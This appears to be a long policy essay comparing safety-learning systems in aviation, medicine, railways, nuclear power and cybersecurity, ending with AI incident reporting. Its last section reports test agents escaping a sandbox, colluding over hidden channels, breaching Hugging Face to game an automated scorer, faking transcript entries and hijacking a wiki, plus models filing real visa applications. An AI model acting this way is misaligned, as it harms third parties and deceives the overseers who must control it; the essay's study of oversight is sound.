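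*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) later examined near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007 on 64 American airlines (the number is from *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, 2016). It found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses that looked dangerous, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of significant danger. The study compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines, such as a stronger safety culture, couldn't have produced these results.

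Fires and ice on the wings belonged to the first kind because they had caused accidents before. The second kind included faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, poor handling while slowing down after landing, and a crew member falling ill. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that people tend to count a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. It gives the example of Southwest Flight 1455, whose crew approached Burbank, California, steeply and fast in March 2000. Similar approaches had worked before, but this time the aircraft ran off the end of the short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

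Near misses are also hard to compare between airports. In a month of radar data described by Georgetown University, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision five times at Memphis and eight times at New York's JFK. The rate was about 30 per 100,000 encounters at Memphis and 5 at JFK. Memphis might have been more dangerous, or its controllers might have been better at handling aircraft close together. With so few cases, the difference might also have been chance.

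Madsen and colleagues' result on other airlines' accidents, from a mostly later period, partly supports Haunschild and Sullivan's suggestion that learning spreads through the industry. Their study tests a different question, so it is not a replication. In both studies, airlines learned from failure, but unevenly.

### Profit, reputation and lawsuits

Airlines would also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes even without investigators. Rose (1990) points out in *Profitability and Product Quality* that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong incentives to punish an unsafe airline, by paying lower fares, demanding higher wages and charging higher premiums. Pérez-Granja and colleagues cite research which found that engine makers also suffer, immediately losing 1.64% on average after an accident, even if they were not responsible.

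Rose tested whether an airline's finances affect its safety, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its expected accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower, which at early-1980s rates means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own record. The link seemed strongest among smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest. She also found no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978.

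Later results are mixed, with Pérez-Granja and colleagues listing six studies that found a link between safety and profits and four that didn't. Their own study, of American airlines from 1991 to 2018, used a method better suited to data in which most airlines have no accidents in most quarters. It found that more profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, but that among airlines that did have accidents, the more profitable ones tended to have more. These mixed results make it hard to claim that profits explain much of the long-term fall in deaths, and even the effect Rose estimated is tiny compared with a 39-fold improvement.

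Liability has a similar weakness. The prospect of paying damages gives an airline a reason to spend on safety, but insurance covers much of the cost, and an airline close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. Even the risk of death has limits as an incentive. Private pilots who neglect their aircraft may die as a result, yet private flying is still about 50 times as accident-prone as commercial flying.

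Commercial incentives also depend on information about which companies are unsafe. Passengers can't tell which of two airlines is more likely to crash if neither has had a crash in 20 years, and an airline that neglects maintenance may go a long time without being found out. After a crash, investigators establish what went wrong and publish it, which helps customers, insurers and claimants hold the right company responsible. Commercial pressure and investigation therefore probably strengthen each other, much as the terrain alarm and the rule requiring it did.

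### How strong the evidence is for each part

The evidence is strongest for accident investigation. Investigators found the valve fault that could reverse the Boeing 737's rudder, and probably nobody would have fixed it without them. Madsen and colleagues also found that airlines improve after other airlines' accidents, as one would expect if investigators were spreading useful lessons. None of this shows how many of the lives saved since 1968 were saved by investigators. The evidence for making investigators independent is weaker, because it consists mainly of cases such as the Alaska Airlines door plug, in which the NTSB criticised a regulator that might have been reluctant to criticise itself.

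There is good evidence that confidential reporting uncovers hazards and some evidence that it gets them fixed, as with the conflicting charts that ASRS pointed out in 2023. Whether it has reduced deaths is much less certain, because nobody can observe the crashes that a corrected chart prevents. Accident rates were also falling before ASRS began, and private pilots use it too, yet their safety record is far worse than the airlines'. Madsen and colleagues did not test confidential reporting directly, but their results suggest that airlines may waste many of the reports that don't describe an obvious danger, which are the ones they could learn something new from.

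The claim that just culture saves lives has the least direct evidence. It depends on less punishment leading to more reports, more reports leading to more repairs, and those repairs preventing crashes. Denmark's reform supports the first step, since reported losses of separation roughly tripled, although the law also made the reports secret, which may have contributed to the rise. The evidence for the later steps is only as strong as the evidence for reporting in general. Just culture may still be worthwhile because it is fairer to the people involved, whether or not it saves lives.

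Better tests of reporting and just culture are possible. American airlines have started ASAP programmes at different times since 1994, so researchers could compare each airline's flights before and after it joined. Crashes are too rare for this comparison, but flight data would show enough unstable approaches. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't see those data.

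## What happened when other industries copied the model

Aviation adopted its reforms together, so their effects are hard to separate. Other industries have borrowed them one or two at a time, and American railways tried confidential reporting at some sites but not at similar ones. Their experience is some of the best evidence on which parts of the system work outside aviation.

### Medicine collected the reports first

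In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Researchers still argue about the figure, but the report persuaded many governments that hospitals had a safety problem, and it recommended learning from aviation. It proposed compulsory reporting of serious harm and voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser mistakes. A similar British report followed in 2000, and within a few years the National Health Service (NHS) had opened the National Reporting and Learning System for England and Wales.

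By the mid-2010s the system was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, as many every 18 months as ASRS has received in 50 years. There was still little evidence that the reporting had made patients safer.

The psychologist Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that healthcare had copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Early reformers had hoped for the medical equivalent of an "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, airlines around the world soon check the same wire in theirs. This works only because aviation already had people whose job was to investigate such defects and get them fixed. Hospitals had no such tradition, so they built databases, which Macrae compared to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways owned in 1989, most of purely historical interest.

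About a fifth of 1.7 million reports in the national system were about patients falling. Hospitals could count falls in other ways, and people rarely learn anything from another report of an ordinary fall. Macrae thought repeated reports of the same kind of event were a sign of a strong reporting culture but a poor learning culture. Airline safety staff, by contrast, worry about receiving too many reports, because they could miss the important ones.

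Many hospital systems also sent reports to the reporter's own manager, whereas airlines usually have a separate safety team that answers to the board. This probably matters a great deal to a junior doctor whose manager was involved in the mistake.

Some researchers saw value in the databases. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from a team that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care, agreed that collecting more reports should not be the goal. But the team had developed a way to extract lessons from existing reports, and they saw an opportunity in more targeted reporting.

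### England's investigator, and the plan to abolish it

Macrae wanted England to have an independent national investigator, and he advised the parliamentary committee that recommended one. An investigation branch opened within the NHS in 2017. In October 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with its own legal powers. HSSIB does not assign blame. A legal "safe space" normally prevents employers and regulators from seeing what staff tell its investigators.

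The UK government now intends to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The idea came from a 2025 review of patient safety bodies by Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England. A fact sheet on the UK government's *Health Bill* argues that removing overlap between these bodies will make responsibilities clearer, and says the safe space will remain. The bill would also give the CQC longer to bring prosecutions.

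Even the CQC has warned that the merger could leave it arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. The conflict would probably arise because the court can order the release of safe-space evidence. The CQC's prosecutors might ask for a nurse's statement that its investigators were trying to keep secret. A nurse who knew that might say less to the investigators. The investigators would also have to judge the CQC's own inspections whenever a hospital harmed patients after passing one.

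In August 2026 the abolition of HSSIB was still only a proposal. HSSIB (2026) has asked that its investigators at least remain a separate unit, and MPs debated an amendment to keep their work operationally independent (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*). In a Commons debate on 6 July (Westminster Brief, *Patient Safety Review*, 2026), one speaker objected that HSSIB was less than three years old and that Dash had failed to make the case for ending it. Less than three years is also too short a time to tell whether HSSIB has made patients safer.

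### Railways tested confidential reporting

American railways were a difficult place to try confidential reporting. Under a 1908 law, injured railway workers must prove that the company was negligent to get compensation, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other. Still, in 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's regulator, began trials of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

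C3RS combines features of ASRS and the airlines' own reporting programmes. An outside body, now NASA, removes names from the reports. A peer review team from the union, the company and the regulator then looks for causes and suggests fixes to management. Workers who report are protected from discipline, within agreed limits.

For *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (2019), Ranney, Davey and colleagues followed each site for five years. Their results do not name the sites, but readers can identify the two freight sites as Sites 1 and 4 because both later withdrew.

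| Site | What they counted | Before, or in low-use months | After, or in high-use months | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site 1 (freight) | Derailments caused by human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% |
| Comparison for Site 1 | The same | 2.15 | 2.35 | +9% (not significant) |
| Site 2 (passenger) | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% |
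| Site 3 (passenger) | Derailments in yards, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) |
| Site 4 (freight) | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% |
| Comparison for Site 4 | The same | 391 | 234 | −40% |

The best evidence comes from Site 1, where workers reported many problems that could cause derailments. In response, the railway added a yard camera and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. Derailments fell by 41%, while a similar site under the same senior manager saw no significant change. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, so it had more room to improve, and it was running another safety programme at the same time.

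The results at Site 2 are less certain, but the explanation is convincing. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way damages the switch, and the next train may derail. Crews used to try to repair the damage themselves to avoid punishment, and sometimes got it wrong. Once they were protected from punishment, they could tell a manager, who had the switch fixed properly. Ranney and colleagues counted a month as "high use" if there was at least one such report. Those months may have been safer for other reasons too, such as better relations between workers and managers.

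Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site, but its derailments fell no faster than those elsewhere on the same railway. The evaluators thought some workers there cared more about immunity than about explaining what had happened. Union members also left the repairs to managers, and few repairs followed. The share of Site 4 workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% over the trial, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%.

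Site 4's experience seems to support Macrae's view that the number of reports matters less than what people do with them. He also thought reports could be brief, because investigators would find out the rest. Brief reports work less well on the railways, because the peer review team doesn't know whom to question. NASA can telephone the reporter for more detail, but only 50 to 60% respond, according to *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024).

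Site 1 left the programme despite its success there, because it feared that NASA's national database would reveal the identity of the site and its workers. Site 4 left after national unions rejected its proposal that every crew member should have to report to get protection. By 2019, eight railways took part in C3RS, all of them carrying passengers.

The wider programme has not clearly repeated the early results. Multer and colleagues found lower accident rates at participating railways in some cases, but not consistently, and they couldn't rule out other explanations. The type of repair may be part of the problem. Of 232 they examined, 71% were administrative or symbolic, such as new procedures and warning signs, and only 16% were engineering changes. Reports also took between 30 and 90 days to reach the peer review team, partly because NASA holds them for a month to protect the reporter.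 (It can send urgent warnings within about five days.)

In March 2023, the largest freight railways all promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals run by one of these railways. Workers didn't trust the trial, perhaps because the company had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year and planned to run this one for a year too. At one terminal, the peer review team replaced some outdated terminology that had become a hazard. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not suggested changing the terminology there. In 1974, United's warning about the approach to Dulles similarly failed to reach other airlines. The evaluation did not measure whether the trial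 made the railway safer.

A research centre within the Department of Transportation, the regulator's parent department, carried out all three evaluations. Even so, Ranney and colleagues published the failure at Site 4 as well as the successes, and their study is a better test of confidential reporting than any done in aviation.

### Nuclear operators police one another

The nuclear industry copied aviation less closely. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

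Reactor owners had a strong financial reason to do so. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit. Suppose an accident does $5.5 billion of damage, the plant has $500 million of insurance, and 100 reactors share the rest. The owners would owe $50 million for each reactor. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact". Another serious accident could also have turned the public and the government against every plant, however well it was run. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared fate.

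INPO sends teams of experienced operators to examine each plant against standards that the companies helped to write. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says that chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session at an annual conference. The executive whose plant ranks last sits among people who might have to pay if it has an accident. INPO can't close a plant, but Devanney says it would be almost impossible to insure one that wasn't a member.

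In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the time James Ellis ran INPO, output was around 91% and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, he told World Nuclear News in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. But Ellis was describing his own organisation's success, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and reactor owners earn more when their plants keep running. Peer review has missed serious hazards. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

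Ellis listed several conditions that other industries may lack. Nuclear companies had one accident that changed everyone's mind, used nearly identical technology, faced little competition from each other and had few trade secrets to protect. According to Claims Journal (2010), the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. Oil companies compete to find and develop new fields, so they have more secrets to protect from visiting rivals. They also don't insure each other the way reactor owners do.

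### Cybersecurity's short-lived board

The idea of an NTSB for computer security dates to a 1991 National Research Council report, according to the Belfer Center. Nobody worked it out in detail until 2021, when more than 70 experts, including leaders from the NTSB and ASRS, took part in a four-month workshop. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) presents the results.

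*Learning from Cyber Incidents* noted that a hacked company may not know about an attack, or may keep it quiet, so investigators have no equivalent of a crash site and must first find out that something happened. It also recommended looking for contributing factors instead of a single root cause, since complex systems rarely fail for one reason. Near-miss reporting had supporters too, but nobody had yet tried it in cybersecurity, and people who reported would need legal protection.

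President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, while Knake and his colleagues were still preparing their report. The board began work in 2022 with government officials and company experts as members, most of whom had other full-time jobs. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which also defends government networks. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had broken into the networks of several federal agencies, but it never reviewed that attack.

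The board completed three reviews. The first covered Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and the second a hacking group called Lapsus$. The third examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, according to The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025). A month after that report, Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. The board could therefore embarrass one of the world's largest companies without subpoena power, although Microsoft had cooperated with the review and might not do so again.

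On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had recently begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone networks. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle on a way of investigating, and a former member expected any successors to have to start again (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a former official who called such removals common under a new administration. They may be common for advisory committees, which is a good reason not to set up an investigative body as an advisory committee.

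### What survived the move

| | English health investigator | Railway reporting | Nuclear peer review | Cyber board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Separate from the regulator, for now | NASA receives reports, but the regulator funds the system | Separate from the regulator, but the industry oversees it | Part of a government department |
| Protection for people who speak up | Legal safe space | No names, and limited protection from discipline | Results stay within the industry | No confidential reporting system |
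| Capacity to investigate | Professional investigators | Local teams with little time | Experienced operators who visit plants | Part-time members without subpoenas |
| Shared incentives | Weak | Mixed, because workers and managers often blame each other | Strong | Weak, because companies compete |
| Power to secure change | Recommendations | Depends on managers | Peer pressure and insurance | Public criticism |

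Confidential reporting was the easiest feature to copy, but it worked only where somebody had the time and authority to fix the problems people reported. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's peer-review body, seems to have the most influence over its members, but it is the hardest to copy. Governments can set up a reporting system in any industry, but companies will not police each other as closely as INPO's members do unless one company's accident would seriously harm them all. A law could create some of that pressure by making companies share liability, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear operators. However, outsiders can't see INPO's rankings, so they have to trust the industry's account of how well peer review works.

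Investigators can easily lose their independence, but establishing them by law offers some protection. The American government ended the cyber board's work with a memo, whereas the British government needs an Act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB and has had to defend the plan in public. The NTSB is also established by law, but that did not stop the White House from dismissing two of its members.

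## How AI incidents are reported and investigated now

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for artificial intelligence. When an AI system does harm or acts without authorisation, its developer usually investigates the incident itself and decides how much to publish. The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

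### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents got out, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

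OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report on 26 August. A second report, published the same day, was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains how the incident began. OpenAI had told each agent to exploit a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000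 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive, but taking out the impossible tasks might have.

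### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood had no legal right to investigate. OpenAI agreed to their inquiry on 29 July and chose the period it would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the request as covering only that week. The investigators took no payment. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

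| Evidence | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Some messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Small parts of many transcripts, and the times of individual actions |
| The models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that accounted for about 5% of the agents | Any use of the unreleased model behind the other 95% |
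| OpenAI's systems | Extra datasets on request | Direct access |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Any power to compel answers |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they substantially revised their findings each time. They praised the staff's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

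The records were less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly because they expected the scorer to read them. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. Because copies of it had joined the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

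Several subjects lay outside the agreement:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the intrusion went
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July

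Other developers probably have most to learn from the first of these. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from strangers. If so, any company that trains agents to work in teams may have the same problem. The investigators could not pursue this explanation because it was out of scope.

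OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model, though the investigators say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI thus controlled what its investigators could disclose, whereas the NTSB controlled what Boeing could disclose in the Alaska Airlines inquiry. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum that carried *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, complained that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing extremely restrictive terms, and called for access like the NTSB's.

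The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants investigators to go further, tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The August report established those facts well, but no independent investigator has since published the longer investigation.

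### What turned up when others looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own tests, and Anthropic found three further incidents. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the breaches going back to April. The evidence had therefore been available for up to three months before Anthropic announced it.

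Such incidents continued after the review. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, 19 of them in August, after the company had announced the results of its July review. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government in October.

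Sometimes someone other than the developer makes an incident public. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks.

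### One breach under three laws

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
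| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What developers must report | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | The same, with an identical definition |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena had already explained why the breach was likely to fall below the threshold.

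SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, and the breach caused none of the harms they cover. Two cover death or injury, caused either by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by a developer losing control of a model. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

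The fourth kind requires no harm, but an incident must pass three tests at once:

- The model deceived its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the first test was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report strengthened the case by showing that agents had faked parts of their records. However, in the examples the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not part of the developer's monitoring. The second test is probably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to elicit deception or a real attack. The third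 is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody, far short of 50 deaths, and did limited financial damage.

A developer may have to investigate an incident fully before it knows whether it must report it. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, since a report is supposed to supply the information. An American airline, by contrast, must report a flight control failure before anyone knows the cause. Even when the state laws apply, they require a report to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

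*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in can therefore be reportable without any deaths or proof of deception.

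Whether an attack must be reported probably depends partly on luck, because the Act's reporting duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the model behind about 95% of the agents was not. If OpenAI had run the test with the unreleased model alone, it might have had no duty to tell the AI Office about the same attack.

OpenAI notified the European authorities of the breach and separately reported the wiki takeover. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the wiki report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". The code also set no obvious deadline for reporting the wiki case, because nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm.

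act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or supplying incomplete information. GovAI adds that the European system does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned.

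### Washington's changing message

No federal law or regulation requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new AI framework had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before they are released. The Hugging Face breach was an incident of this kind.

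On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, after Anthropic had reported the visa applications, the task force announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

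It wasn't clear that reporting had become mandatory. On 17 October Clayton said the task force was still considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process, and it had 120 days to make recommendations to the president. Counting from its creation, the deadline is about 1 February 2027.

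On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. Neither definition requires injury, deception or catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face breach would count, and the visa applications probably would too. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the definition doesn't apply.

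In November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months to encourage companies to report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. This is closer to the bargain the FAA offers pilots, but companies can't rely on it until the agencies say what they will do.

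In September, leading developers also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. Delo notes that it sets no deadlines for reporting incidents and does not require companies to notify a regulator. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported after a White House meeting that the companies had promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that a committee to assess compliance should meet by 31 January 2027.

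One of several bills before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably have missed most or all of the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

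### SAFE, a confidential system without immunity

On 4 August a group of technology companies proposed a reporting system of their own, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft. Hugging Face had just suffered a breach, and CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on that breach.

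Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice, tests and detection rules where appropriate. The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as a model but describes it as a system for analysing "flight accidents", which are among the few events ASRS does not keep confidential.

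The announcement is vague about details that would determine how well SAFE worked. It promises "timely notification" but gives no deadline. Reviews would cover the models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers involved in an incident, but the announcement doesn't specify which records companies must keep or for how long. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of agents' actions because the transcripts did not include them, and SAFE's reviewers could face the same problem months after an incident.

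SAFE also offers no legal protection to those who report. It leaves existing legal, contractual and regulatory duties in place, and as a private group, it cannot waive government penalties. A developer that reported an incident to SAFE could still face a fine from the Commission or a lawsuit from the company its agents had attacked.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares the SAFE proposal with ASRS, which he has used. He once entered controlled airspace by mistake because another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction. He reported the mistake because he trusted NASA. SAFE has no comparable neutral body. The participating organisations would run it, and governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential while the lessons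 become public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. Under his proposal, a company could correct errors before publication but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

Justin Flores, a reader commenting on the article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's incidents. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report. But an AI company whose agents misbehave in a private test may reasonably expect that nobody will find out. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. That is true, but a company would still have little to gain by adding its own failures.

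### What public databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue to which anyone can submit reports. It relies largely on press accounts. Incident 1360, for example, is based on a single Politico article, *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). According to four officials cited in the article, the acting head of CISA, the American cyber defence agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT.

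Adding an incident to the database requires nobody's permission, so a developer can't keep embarrassing material out once a newspaper has published it. But someone has to tell the newspaper about the incident first. ASRS reports come from the people involved, whereas the database usually relies on a journalist's account, which may be based only on an anonymous official or a company statement.

This leaves out incidents that only the developer can see. The first of Anthropic's visa applications dates from May, but the public did not hear of it until October. Flores gives another example, in which a firewall at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, caught an AI agent escaping from its training environment. The researchers first took it for an ordinary security incident. They described it as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and Flores says the media took months to notice.

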